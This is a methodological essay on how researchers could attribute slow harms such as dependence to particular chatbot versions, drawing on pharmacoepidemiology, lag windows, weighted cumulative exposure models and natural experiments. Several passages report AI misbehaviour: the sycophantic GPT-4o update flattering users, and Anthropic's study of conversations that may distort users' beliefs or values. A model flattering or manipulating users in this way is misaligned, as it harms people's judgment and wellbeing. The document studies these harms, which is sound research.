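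The main analysis added up hours of calls without separating network generations, so Feychting and colleagues inferred the technology from the dates of use. Long-term use before recruitment was on second-generation (2G) phones or older analogue ones, so their findings about long-term effects apply to those phones. Their 2024 paper therefore mostly covers phones from the 1990s and 2000s, and they left newer networks to later follow-up.

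The change from 2G to 3G phones matters less than it might seem, because a call on a 2G phone exposes the brain to far more radiation. If the older phones did no harm, the newer ones probably don't either. Researchers can't reason this way about chatbots, because no known dose falls steadily from one version to the next. For example, a newer model may flatter users less but remember more about them.

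*Long-term effect of mobile phone use on sleep quality* (Tettamanti, Auvinen and colleagues, 2020) separated 2G from 3G calls using phone companies' records of the network on which each call began. The study followed 24,169 COSMOS participants in Sweden and Finland. People in the top tenth for call time had higher odds of insomnia four years later (odds ratio 1.24, 1.03 to 1.51). A 3G phone transmits at roughly 1/150 of the power of a 2G phone, so the researchers divided 3G minutes by 150 and repeated the analysis. The odds ratio fell to 1.09 (0.89 to 1.33).

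If radiation caused the insomnia, weighting the minutes by radiation should have strengthened the link. The cause was more likely something else that goes with heavy phone use, such as stress or interrupted nights. Among the Swedish participants, calls or texts woke 30 percent of the heaviest callers at night, compared with 15 percent of the lightest.

Chatbot researchers could weight hours of use by each version's flattery score in the same way. If the weighted hours predict dependence better than the unweighted hours, flattery is a plausible cause. If the unweighted hours predict it better, researchers should look at time spent or at the circumstances of heavy users. They would need usage logs, since people remember their own use badly. In Interphone, an earlier study of phones and brain tumours, the heaviest users reported more than four times the hours that phone companies had recorded.

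### Survivors and choosers

A study that recruits existing users misses people who quit during earlier versions, so it can make a new version look safer than the last even when both are equally harmful. Suppose 1,000 people start using version A, and 100 of them are prone to a harm that makes people quit. In the first year, 50 of those 100 suffer the harm and leave. Version B then replaces A and is just as harmful, so over the next year it harms half of the 50 susceptible people who remain, or 25 of the 950 users. The yearly rate falls from 5 percent to 2.6 percent only because half of the susceptible people left before B was introduced.

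Dependence creates the opposite error, because dependent people tend to stay. If 50 of 1,000 users become dependent and half of the other 950 leave, the 50 make up almost 10 percent of the remaining users, nearly twice the true rate. Most participants in the year-long Character.AI study had already used the platform for more than three months, so either error could have affected it. Drug researchers avoid both by following patients from their first prescription and continuing to count those who stop.

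People also choose their models. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement from the app, it said 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Most users couldn't choose it, because the app still offered it only to paying customers. Those who sought it out, like Nadia, might well be more dependent than GPT-5.2 users even if the two models had identical effects.

Routing can create the same bias even when users don't choose the model that responds. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that ChatGPT can override the selected model in sensitive conversations. The models that receive these conversations will have unusually many users in crisis, and a careless analyst would conclude that the models cause the crises. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, as when a medicine appears to make people sick because sick people are more likely to take it.

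One remedy is to compare people by the default model their plan gave them on a given date, regardless of which model actually replied. Because some people switch models, this shrinks the measured difference between groups, but distress no longer determines who is in which group. The method only works when a company gives similar people different defaults at the same time.

### A rising trend at Anthropic

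Even a company with access to its own records can struggle to separate the effects of a new model version from those of other changes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads someone to believe false things, adopt value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

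Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so to study change over time, Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year but stayed below 10 percent. It increased sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

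Sharma and colleagues state that their data do not support attributing the rise to any model version. The rate increased over several months, not in one step at the release. Risky topics such as relationships and health also became more common, although the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who rate conversations may have changed.

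A better model could raise the percentage of rated conversations with disempowerment potential without adding any such conversations. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 400 complaints about simple mistakes and 20 conversations with disempowerment potential, or 2 percent. If a new model makes half as many mistakes, 200 of the complaints disappear, and the same 20 conversations become 2.5 percent of the remaining 800.

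The refusal to attribute the rise to a particular version seems right, but the new models could still have contributed to it. People can take weeks to move to a new model and longer to start confiding in it, so a slow effect of the model might also produce a gradual rise. Anthropic could test part of this by replaying the same sample of opening messages to the old and new snapshots, which would hold the users constant. It would still need to follow individuals over time, because Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately and their data cannot show whether anyone's beliefs shifted from month to month.

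### Randomising access or behaviour

Random assignment prevents bias from people choosing their own model, but a year-long trial can rarely keep participants on one named version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to pin the version by using one fixed snapshot throughout. Recent Anthropic snapshots have stayed available to developers for 12 to 14 months, so a one-year trial would just fit if it began soon after release. The results would then describe a model about to be retired, running without the app's own instructions and memory.

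The alternative is to randomise something that outlasts any version, such as access. A trial that gives half its participants an assistant for a year can show whether the product, as it changed over that year, caused harm. The main threat to such a trial is that people in the no-AI group will use a chatbot anyway. If a quarter of them use it as much as the AI group does, a true loss of 8 points will appear as a difference of only 6 between the groups.

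Participants can also affect one another. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a Facebook experiment in which people could see how many others had voted. The experiment produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends. Chatbot users are less connected than Facebook users, but an office worker with an assistant may still use it to write letters for a colleague without one. Assigning whole offices to one group or the other reduces this problem.

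It is often better to randomise how a model behaves than who has access to it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues used one model for four weeks, but a company could run a similar comparison through a year of updates. It would prepare a less flattering variant of each new version, and each participant would stay in either the ordinary or the less flattering group all year. The difference between the groups would give the effect of the extra flattery, averaged over that year's versions. Researchers could also see whether the gap widened after a particular update. After every release, they would have to check that the two variants still behaved differently, because instructions that reduce flattery in one model may have no effect on the next.

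### Delaying an update at random

A company can study the update itself by randomising when people receive it. Suppose 10,000 users consent, and half get the new version immediately while the other half get it three months later. Comparing the two groups during those three months shows the fast effects of the new version relative to the old one. The study continues after everyone is using the same version.

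At the end of the year, 180 people in the early group are dependent, compared with 230 in the late group. Both groups lived through the same year and spent the last nine months on the same versions. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, so three more months on the old version instead of the new one probably caused the 50 extra cases. Of the five designs, only this one can link a late-appearing harm to a particular update without relying on people's choices.

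The design's main drawbacks are that the old version must be kept running and people must be asked to wait. A company could not justify delaying an update that fixes a known danger. The design also measures only the effect of the extra three months, which may be small if the harm takes a year of exposure to develop.

OpenAI already runs something close to a short version of this design. Before launching the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it tested the model with a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these users seemed to like the model. The company launched it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

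The test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If a company kept a list of who was in each test group and asked everyone about dependence a year later, it would have a long-term randomised study at little extra cost. The follow-up would reveal more if the original test had lasted longer.

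### Comparing before and after a release

Most outside researchers can't randomise anything, so they compare what happened before and after a release. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, covering December 2022 to November 2025. For each topic, they fitted a line that could bend at any of twelve major model releases:

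share of posts on day t = β₀ + γ₁ max(0, t − τ₁) + … + γ₁₂ max(0, t − τ₁₂)

Here β₀ is the starting share, τ₁ is the date of the first release, and γ₁ is the change in slope from that date on. The term max(0, t − τ₁) is zero until the release and then grows by one each day.

Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about emotional attachment to it, began to increase steadily soon after GPT-4o appeared in May 2024. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring method that could have detected this increase by October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update. They could see the slow change because they had 18 months of posts from after the release.

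It is less clear whether GPT-4o caused the change. The trend line can bend only on release dates, so the effects of anything else that began around the same time, such as press coverage or an influx of new users, can be mistaken for effects of the release. The mix of topics also depends on what people think is worth posting. As ChatGPT became ordinary, people posted less about basic use, which by itself raises the share of every other topic. Dai and colleagues call their method a simplified interrupted time series and note that formal causal claims would need further analysis.

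Studies with shorter windows mainly capture first impressions. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which analyzed Reddit posts around model releases, found that reactions in roughly the first nine days after GPT-5's release correlated at 0.78 with the results for the full period. Nine days seem to be enough to learn what people think of a new model, but they are far too few to study a harm that takes a year to develop.

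Comparing the periods before and after an update can give the wrong answer about slow harm. Suppose 1,000 people start using version A on the same day, and it triggers a harm in 200 of them that will eventually appear even if they stop using A. The time until the harm appears follows the earlier onset curve, with a median of 12 months and a shape of 2. Six months after these people start, a harmless version B replaces A.

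| Period compared | Cases before the switch | Cases after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| One month on each side | 9 | 10 |
| Six months on each side | 32 | 68 |

A caused every case, and B is harmless. But with the short window, the switch from A to B seems to make no difference, and with the longer window, B seems to cause twice as much harm as A.

### Two sudden changes

The sycophantic GPT-4o update was a nearly ideal natural experiment for studying fast effects. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back before paying users did, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Nobody used the update for much more than five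 days, only about three of them before the prompt changed.

ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, so even a rare effect could have reached many people. If the flattery triggered episodes of mania within days, for example, health records might show cases rising that weekend and falling the following week. OpenAI had not actively announced the update, so publicity is unlikely to explain the first reactions.

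Researchers can learn almost nothing about slow harm from the same event. Some people may have formed a belief that weekend and kept it, but nearly all users got the update within a day of each other, so no similar group stayed on the old version for a year as a comparison. The rollback reached free and paying users only hours apart.

A change to the companion app Replika shows how comparing with other periods helps. In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, the company removed erotic role-play from the app. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika, 3,072 from the weeks before the change and 9,721 from the weeks after. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points.

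To find out whether this was just the time of year, they did the same calculation for 2022, when the share fell by 1 point:

effect of the change = (after − before in 2023) − (after − before in 2022) = 11 − (−1) = 12 points

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. De Freitas and colleagues looked at another Replika update, in June 2023, after which the share of negative posts fell by 4 points. So neither the season nor updates in general explain the reaction.

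Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13 percent) to 63 (0.65 percent). The rate increased fivefold, but from a very small base, and the comparisons with 2022 and with the other update concerned the tone of posts rather than mentions of mental health problems. The number of posts per day also quadrupled, so many of the people who posted after the change may not have posted before it.

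The study is good evidence that suddenly changing a companion's behaviour can distress people who are attached to it. It doesn't show whether a year with Replika had already harmed them, or whether the change spared some of them a harm that would have appeared in 2024.

### Losing a model

Studies of a retirement have the same limit. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. The posts date from 6 to 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then brought it back, so they don't cover the retirement of February 2026. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model, 13 percent described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6 percent did both.

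These figures can't be read as rates among users, because the posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, and the people posting cared enough to join a protest. Anger is also a poor measure of attachment. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that about half of the posts with words like "forced" demanded rights, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no such language. Grief was about equally common regardless of how strongly a post complained of being forced, although this comparison included few posts.

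People's feelings about losing a model are different from the effects it had on them while they used it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users would forget very little, and someone analyzing the result naively would conclude that the app had taught them very little. Scientists use the term hysteresis for cases like this, where an effect does not simply reverse when its cause goes away. If Nadia's writing got weaker over two years of having ChatGPT write her letters, a week without it would not restore her skill.

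The short-term effects of withdrawal can also be misleading about long-term harm. Smokers who quit for two weeks often become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week study would make smoking look good for them. Similarly, someone who loses access to GPT-4o may be miserable for two weeks but better off a year later. Retiring a model also doesn't end chatbot use, since people like Nadia switch straight to another model.

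A better study would start before the retirement and continue for at least a year. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's removal from the app, which is enough for a baseline survey if the researchers have already written it. They could then compare people who lost the model in February with the business and education customers who kept it inside custom GPTs for another seven weeks. If GPT-4o was maintaining a harm that fades without it, the first group should start to recover about seven weeks earlier. If neither group recovers, the harm may be lasting, or the newer models may be maintaining it.

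### How many people a study needs

Suppose one version causes dependence in 2 percent of its users in a year and another in 3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With rates of 0.02 and 0.03, n is about 3,800. Six versions would need about 23,000 people, each of whom uses one version for a year.

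Less favourable conditions raise the numbers quickly:

| Condition | People per version | Six versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent against 3 percent, as above | 3,800 | 23,000 |
| 10 percent of labels swapped between the two versions | 6,000 | 36,000 |
| Significance level of 0.5 percent | 6,500 | 39,000 |
| 63 percent of participants drop out | 10,300 | 62,000 |
| 2 percent against 2.5 percent | 13,800 | 83,000 |

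*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the stricter significance level of 0.5 percent for new causal claims. That level would also suit a comparison of six versions, because comparing all 15 pairs gives 15 chances of a false positive. The calculation uses the dropout rate from the Character.AI study and assumes that people leave at random.

Few companies would keep six groups of people on six versions for a year. A more realistic study would follow everyone as the default version changes. If each default lasts 63 days, each person provides about a sixth of a year of data per version, so the study needs about 22,600 people, almost the same total as before. But this works only if the harm appears while people are still using the version that caused it. For a slow harm, most cases would appear under a later version, and the result would depend on the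 rule for assigning cases to versions.

The biggest trial of chatbots and dependence so far had about 2,000 participants, far fewer than either total. OpenAI could enroll 23,000 people by recruiting roughly one in 43,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Researchers with less money could instead compare ordinary with reduced flattery. That trial has only two groups, so at the same rates it needs about 7,600 people, however many versions the company releases that year.

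## Assigning observed harm to particular versions

Even with perfect usage logs, researchers have to decide which past use a harm counts against, and the rule they choose can completely change which versions the harm is assigned to. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot for a year. They all use version A from January to April, B from May to August and C from September to December. Only A does harm. It causes 100 cases of dependence that would not otherwise have happened, and these appear evenly from July to December, at about 17 a month.

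If an analyst assigns each case to the version in use at the time, B will get 33 cases, C will get 67 and A will get none. The company might then withdraw C, which is harmless, and bring back A.

### Four rules from drug safety

Drug researchers mostly use one of four rules. The table applies each of them to the 100 extra cases.

| Rule | What a case counts against | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
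| Current exposure | The version in use when the case appears | 0 | 33 | 67 |
| Exposure plus a lag window of four months | Any version in use now or within the past four months | 33 | 100 | 67 |
| Ever exposed | Every version used so far | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Cumulative exposure | All versions used so far, in proportion to months of use | 44 | 41 | 15 |

Two rows add up to more than 100 because one case can be counted under several versions. To keep the example simple, the last row divides each case among versions by months of use. Drug studies usually relate a person's risk to their total dose instead.

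None of the rules gives the right answer, which is 100, 0 and 0. The current-exposure rule assigns no cases to A. The ever-exposed rule assigns all of A's cases to A but makes B appear equally harmful.

Each rule depends on an assumption about how long the harm takes to appear. Langan, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, point out that a drug someone took long ago is unlikely to cause an allergic reaction today but could contribute to a cancer. Counting only the past 30 days means assuming that a dose taken 29 days ago matters and one taken 31 days ago does not. In RECORD-PE, their checklist for drug studies, they ask researchers to justify the rule they choose, because different rules can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

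The current-exposure rule would attribute Nadia's writing problem to GPT-6, which came out months after her decline began. The ever-exposed rule would attribute it to all fourteen versions she had used.

### What a lag can correct

Researchers can also count each case against the version the person was using a fixed number of months earlier.

| Lag | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33 | 67 |
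| 3 months | 17 | 67 | 17 |
| 6 months | 67 | 33 | 0 |

A lag of six months assigns most of the cases to the right version. It still assigns the November and December cases to B, because people were using B six months earlier. No single lag can assign all 100 cases correctly, because people used A for only four months and the cases appeared over six. In real data, the delay will also vary from person to person.

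A lag at the start of use can also help avoid mistaking a cause of use for its effect. Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for the early symptoms of an undiagnosed disease, and the drug then appears to cause the disease. Langan and colleagues call this protopathic bias. Similarly, someone who is already withdrawing from friends may turn to a chatbot for company. Ignoring cases in the first few months of use removes some of these false links, but it also excludes any real harm that appears quickly.

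### What people who joined in May reveal

Suppose another 10,000 people, similar to the first group, join in May and use B and C but never A. Without any chatbot, each group would have had 30 cases of dependence between July and December.

| | Versions used | Cases, July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Joined in January | A, B, C | 130 |
| Joined in May | B, C | 30 |

Both groups use the same version in any given month, so the current version alone cannot explain why one group has 100 more cases. The obvious difference is that only the January group used A.

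That group has also used the chatbot for longer. Researchers can check whether this explains the difference by following the May group through its own twelfth month. If the May group still has only five cases a month, length of use is not the explanation.

A combined effect is harder to rule out. Perhaps A got people into the habit of confiding in a chatbot, and the habit became harmful only when they continued it with B. The January group would then have 100 extra cases and the May group none, exactly as in the table. To test this, researchers would need some people who used A and then stopped.

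### Arthritis patients who switch drugs

Registers of biological drugs for arthritis have dealt with this kind of problem for more than twenty years. Many of these drugs block tumour necrosis factor (TNF), a protein that drives inflammation. When one drug fails or causes side effects, doctors often try another, so a patient may have taken three by the time a cancer appears.

The registers keep following patients after they stop a drug. According to *Switching TNF antagonists in patients with chronic arthritis*, the Spanish register BIOBADASER records the start and end dates of each treatment, the main reason for stopping, and adverse events during and after treatment. Researchers can use those dates to apply several attribution rules to the same patients. The reason for stopping also matters because patients who switch after a side effect may differ from those who switch because the drug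 did not work.

The British register also includes patients with active arthritis who take older, conventional drugs, so researchers can estimate how many cancers to expect without the biological drugs. *Characteristics and safety outcomes of rheumatoid arthritis patients treated with AMGEVITA®* describes a study that uses the register to follow users of Amgevita, a close copy of the anti-TNF drug adalimumab. The study began in November 2019 and is due to report in October 2027.

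For an infection, it makes sense to look first at the patient's current drug. One study that Langan and colleagues cite counted tuberculosis cases in two ways, against the current drug and against the most recent one. Counting against the most recent drug includes infections that appear after a patient stops treatment. But if the patient has switched drugs, both methods count the case against the new one. For a cancer that takes years to develop, researchers therefore need a long lag window or the ever-exposed rule, even though the same case may then count against several drugs.

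Langan and colleagues report that guidelines for these registers now suggest that research groups studying the same question use similar attribution rules. Otherwise, two registers could report different risks for the same drug because they counted differently. A shared rule can still give every group the same wrong answer. For chatbots, it would be sensible for every study to report results in at least three ways: by current version, by current version plus an agreed lag window, and by every version ever used.

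### The dispute over lymphoma

Anti-TNF drugs also treat inflammatory bowel disease, and researchers have long disagreed about whether the drugs cause lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. In *Is There a Risk of Lymphoma Associated With Anti-tumor Necrosis Factor Drugs*, Ferraro, Leonardi and colleagues (2019) reviewed 14 studies of patients with the disease and counted four as finding a significant link with lymphoma or with a group of cancers that included it. But one of the four had a hazard ratio of 1.44 with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 2.42, which is not significant by the usual standard.

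Only three of the 14 studies used a lag to exclude cancers that appeared too soon after the drug to have been caused by it. The lags ranged from three months to two years. Three months seems short for a cancer that may take years to develop, and the French study used its lags of three and six months only as a secondary check.

The French study was the largest. Patients who took an anti-TNF drug alone had 2.41 times the lymphoma rate of patients who took neither these drugs nor thiopurines, an older type of immune suppressant (95 percent confidence interval 1.60 to 3.64). The absolute risk was small, at 32 lymphomas in 77,229 person-years, or about one case for every 2,400 people treated for a year. A Danish study of blood and lymphatic cancers found a ratio of 0.90 (0.42 to 1.91). The two intervals overlap, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

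Some of the studies assigned time to the wrong treatment. One US study counted patients as untreated once their prescription ran out. Ferraro and colleagues think this concentrated the risk in the treated group. It could also have lowered the treated group's apparent risk, because a lymphoma that began during treatment but appeared after the prescription ran out would count as an untreated case.

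A study of the anti-TNF drug infliximab counted patients as exposed before they had started taking it. Those earlier months were almost certain to be free of lymphoma, because a patient who developed it would probably not have started the drug. Counting these months as exposure makes a drug look safer than it is, an error epidemiologists call immortal time bias. A chatbot study would make the same mistake if it labelled everyone who ever used version C as a C user from January onwards.

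Switching makes the dispute harder to settle because there is good evidence that thiopurines raise the risk of lymphoma. If a patient takes a thiopurine for three years, moves to an anti-TNF drug and develops a lymphoma six months later, the current-exposure rule attributes the lymphoma to the anti-TNF drug. Ferraro and colleagues conclude that the studies can neither confirm nor exclude a link.

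### Giving past use different weights

Instead of choosing one fixed lag, researchers can let the data suggest how much past use matters at each delay. Marie-Pierre Sylvestre and Michal Abrahamowicz published the most widely used way of doing this, the weighted cumulative exposure model, in 2009. As Poirot-Bourdain, Van Straaten and colleagues (2026), in *survivalGPU*, present it, the model is

h(u) = h₀(u) × exp[ β Σₜ w(u − t) X(t) + Σₛ ηₛ Zₛ(u) ]

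| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u | The time at which researchers assess the risk |
| h(u) | The hazard: the rate at which people still free of the harm develop it at time u |
| h₀(u) | The baseline hazard, for someone with no exposure and every other factor at zero |
| t | An earlier time, from the start of the study up to u |
| X(t) | The amount of use at time t, such as hours a week |
| w(u − t) | The weight given to use that took place u − t ago |
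| β | The overall strength of the effect |
| Zₛ(u) and ηₛ | Another factor, such as age or earlier loneliness, and the strength of its effect |

The first sum runs over all past times, and the second over all other factors. If only the weight at zero delay is nonzero, the model depends only on current exposure. If all weights are equal, it depends on cumulative exposure, and an hour of use in January counts as much as an hour yesterday.

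Researchers estimate the weights as a smooth curve made of a few joined pieces, and set them to zero beyond a chosen cutoff. They cannot estimate β and the weights separately, because doubling β and halving every weight gives the same risk. They therefore estimate their product, and report how much higher the risk is with one history of use than with another.

*WCE package* (Sylvestre, Beauchamp and Abrahamowicz, 2018), the guide to the method's software, uses simulated data on 500 people taking a drug. It compares someone who took the drug for the past 30 days with someone who took the same dose for 30 days about two months earlier. The recent user's hazard is 1.73, 1.60 or 1.48 times the earlier user's, depending on whether the weight curve has one, two or three joins.

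The three curves fit the data almost equally well. Their scores on a standard measure of fit differ by less than 2.5 points, and *The weighted cumulative exposure method and its application to pharmacoepidemiology* (Kelly, Salter and Pratt, 2023) treats differences below 4 as negligible. The data can show that recent doses matter more, but not exactly how much more.

Kelly and colleagues found 17 drug studies that had estimated weights from data. The method fitted better than simpler rules in 10 of the 11 studies that compared them. One study examined steroids and serious infections in people with rheumatoid arthritis. Recent doses mattered most, but infection was also linked to doses from up to two and a half years earlier, which a rule that counted only current exposure would have left out. The weights for distant exposures are often the least reliable, because fewer people have records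 that go back that far.

A better fit doesn't make a result causal. *Impact of time-varying cumulative bevacizumab exposures on survival* (Guilloteau, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a randomised trial of a cancer drug in 382 patients. Comparing the groups as randomised showed no clear effect on deaths (hazard ratio 1.14, 0.90 to 1.44). In the analysis of doses actually received, the third of treated patients with the highest total dose had half the death rate of the control group. Guilloteau and colleagues warn that this may be partly because patients in poor health received less of the drug. Similarly, people who use a chatbot for many months will differ from those who give it up, however carefully researchers weight the hours of use.

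### Extending the model to several versions

To separate versions, researchers can give each one its own weights:

h(u) = h₀(u) × exp[ Σᵥ Σₜ wᵥ(u − t) Xᵥ(t) + Σₛ ηₛ Zₛ(u) ]

Here v is a version, Xᵥ(t) is how much the person used that version at time t, and wᵥ is the version's weight curve, which now includes the strength of its effect.

Suppose that each weekly hour with version A has a weight of 0 for the first five months and 0.02 after that, and that B and C always have weights of 0. Someone who used A for ten hours a week from January to April has a weighted total of 0.8 in December (4 months × 10 hours a week × 0.02). Since exp(0.8) is about 2.2, that person's risk under the model is about 2.2 times that of a similar person who joined in May, although both have been using C since September.

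*Multiple exposure distributed lag models with variable selection* (2021) tests a related approach on simulated data with several exposures at once. Estimating separate weights over time for each exposure gave nearly unbiased results. Averaging each exposure over time gave substantially biased estimates for every exposure except the one whose effect was constant. A study that adds up people's hours with each version could be biased in the same way.

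The standard software is not designed for this. Kelly and colleagues note that it estimates weights for one exposure and does not account for switching between drugs. It also requires everyone to enter the study at the same time, which excludes the May group unless researchers have followed its members as non-users since January. Other tools exist, including *pammtools*, which Bender and Scheipl (2018) describe for cumulative effects. Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. Poirot-Bourdain and colleagues fitted the single-exposure model to 100,000 patients in about 10 seconds on a graphics processor, while the older software took two and a half hours.

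### When everyone switches on the same day

The statistical model compares each person who develops the harm with everyone who is still free of it at that moment. If they have all used A, B and C for the same number of hours on the same dates, no software can separate the versions' effects.

Differences in hours of use help only a little in separating the versions' effects. Heavy users have had more of every version, so their extra risk in December reflects A, B and C together. If each person's weekly hours stay the same all year, comparing heavy with light users gives one total effect for each month, or 12 totals, but the model has 24 unknown weights. A has 12 because its effects can appear from zero to 11 months after use, B has 8 and C has 4.

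Adding people who joined later gives researchers more totals without adding any unknowns:

| When people joined | Monthly totals | Unknown weights | What researchers can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 24 | Only A's effects before May |
| January and May | 20 | 24 | A from B and C |
| January, May and September | 24 | 24 | All three versions |

Researchers can isolate A's effect by comparing the May group with the other group, because both use B and C in the same way from May onwards. They can't separate the effects of B and C after August until they add people who started with C. These counts assume that the groups are alike, that the effects add up in the statistical model and that the estimates contain no random error. In a real study, 24 totals for 24 unknowns would leave no extra data for checking the model.

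Researchers could assume that all three versions have weight curves of the same shape and differ only in strength. That leaves 12 weights and 2 relative strengths, or 14 unknowns, which is too many to determine from the January group's 12 totals. A stronger assumption, such as a simple formula for the curve, would produce an answer, but the answer would depend partly on the formula. If the formula is wrong, researchers could attribute harm to a harmless version on the basis of an estimate that looks very precise.

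Statistical adjustment for switching has the same limit. A common method, described in *Adjusting for switches to multiple treatments*, stops following patients when they switch and gives extra weight to similar patients who do not. This works only if nobody is certain to switch. When a company withdraws a model from its app, everyone who keeps using the app has to switch, so there are no similar users left to weight.

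Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend looking for natural experiments in which people's versions differ. Such a difference arose in August 2025 when some paying users returned to GPT-4o, although they chose to do so. Parikh and colleagues also point out that chatbots adapt to each user. Two people with identical version histories may therefore have had quite different exposures.

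### Partial answers

When researchers can't separate the versions, they can often limit how many cases each one could have caused. Suppose everyone joined in January, and a comparison with non-users has shown that the chatbot caused 100 extra cases. Version C was not available until September, so it cannot have caused the 33 of those cases that occurred in July and August, and its share is between 0 and 67.

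Knowing how quickly the harm can develop narrows the limits further. The table assumes that each case has one cause and cannot appear until some minimum time after the person first uses the version responsible.

| Minimum time from first use | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 67 |
| 2 months | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 33 |
| 3 months | 17 to 100 | 0 to 83 | 0 to 17 |
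| 4 months | 33 to 100 | 0 to 67 | 0 |

If the harm takes at least four months to appear, version C can't have caused any of the cases, and version A must have caused at least a third of them. These ranges are wide, but they show that withdrawing C would be a mistake. They are only as reliable as the evidence for the four-month minimum, which has to come from a separate source, such as a study that tests people every month.

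Researchers can also estimate one effect for a group of versions. With the January and May groups, they can report a separate effect for A and a joint effect for B and C. For ChatGPT, they might treat all the GPT-4o updates as one exposure. Like any average over a model family, a joint effect can hide one harmful version, so researchers should list the versions it covers. Even a joint effect close to zero does not show that every version is harmless, since one may do harm while another reduces it.

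### Choosing the lag after seeing the data

In the earlier example, C gets 67 cases with no lag, B gets 67 with a lag of three months, and A gets 67 with a lag of six. Someone who chooses the lag afterwards can therefore attribute two-thirds of the cases to whichever version they like.

Honest researchers can make the same mistake. If they test three versions at six lags, they run 18 tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, a 5 percent false-positive rate would give them a 60 percent chance of at least one significant result. Overlapping lags make the chance lower, but it would still be well above 5 percent.

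This problem was part of a dispute over whether formaldehyde causes leukaemia. In a large study of American industrial workers, the link between peak exposure and leukaemia weakened when researchers extended the follow-up from 1994 to 2004. They suggested that the risk rises for only a limited time after exposure, so longer follow-up dilutes the increase. Rhomberg, Bailey and colleagues (2011), in *Is exposure to formaldehyde in air causally associated with leukemia?*, call this a post hoc explanation and object that the researchers had the data to test it but did not. They also warn against choosing a measure of exposure because it has the strongest link with the disease.

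Rhomberg and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Gradient, argue against a link between formaldehyde and leukaemia. The US Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that formaldehyde causes leukaemia in people. The proposed explanation is plausible, because leukaemia risk after radiation exposure also rises and later falls. But an explanation that researchers devise to fit a result needs support from other data.

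Researchers can still let the data guide the choice, as the weighted model requires, but they have to account for the extra uncertainty. In her doctoral thesis, *Flexible modelling for the cumulative effects of time-varying exposure, weighted by recency*, Sylvestre (2008) did this by drawing many random samples from the data and choosing the best curve again in each one. If the chosen curve varies a lot from sample to sample, the confidence intervals become wider.

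Researchers are safer still if they set the main rule and lag before looking at the results, also publish the results for other lags, and test the conclusion on new people. In the three-version example, they might suspect from the January group that harm begins six months after someone first uses A. They could test this on people who joined in February. If they are right, that group's extra cases should begin in August. If the real cause is B, and the harm begins two months after people first use it, the extra cases should begin in July, as they did in the January group.

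## Using incident reports to find slow harms and assess single cases

The methods described so far require researchers to have followed a group of people. But most harms come to light when a user, a relative or a doctor reports that something has gone wrong. Drug regulators have collected such reports for decades and search them for signals, which are patterns that suggest a harm and call for a proper study. This works well for sudden, unusual reactions but much less well for harms like Nadia's.

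### How regulators find a signal

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs one of the largest collections, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Patients and health professionals report to it voluntarily, but manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. De Bie, Ferrajolo and colleagues found in *Pediatric Drug Safety Surveillance in FDA-AERS* (2015) that about 90 percent of 106,122 reports about children came through manufacturers.

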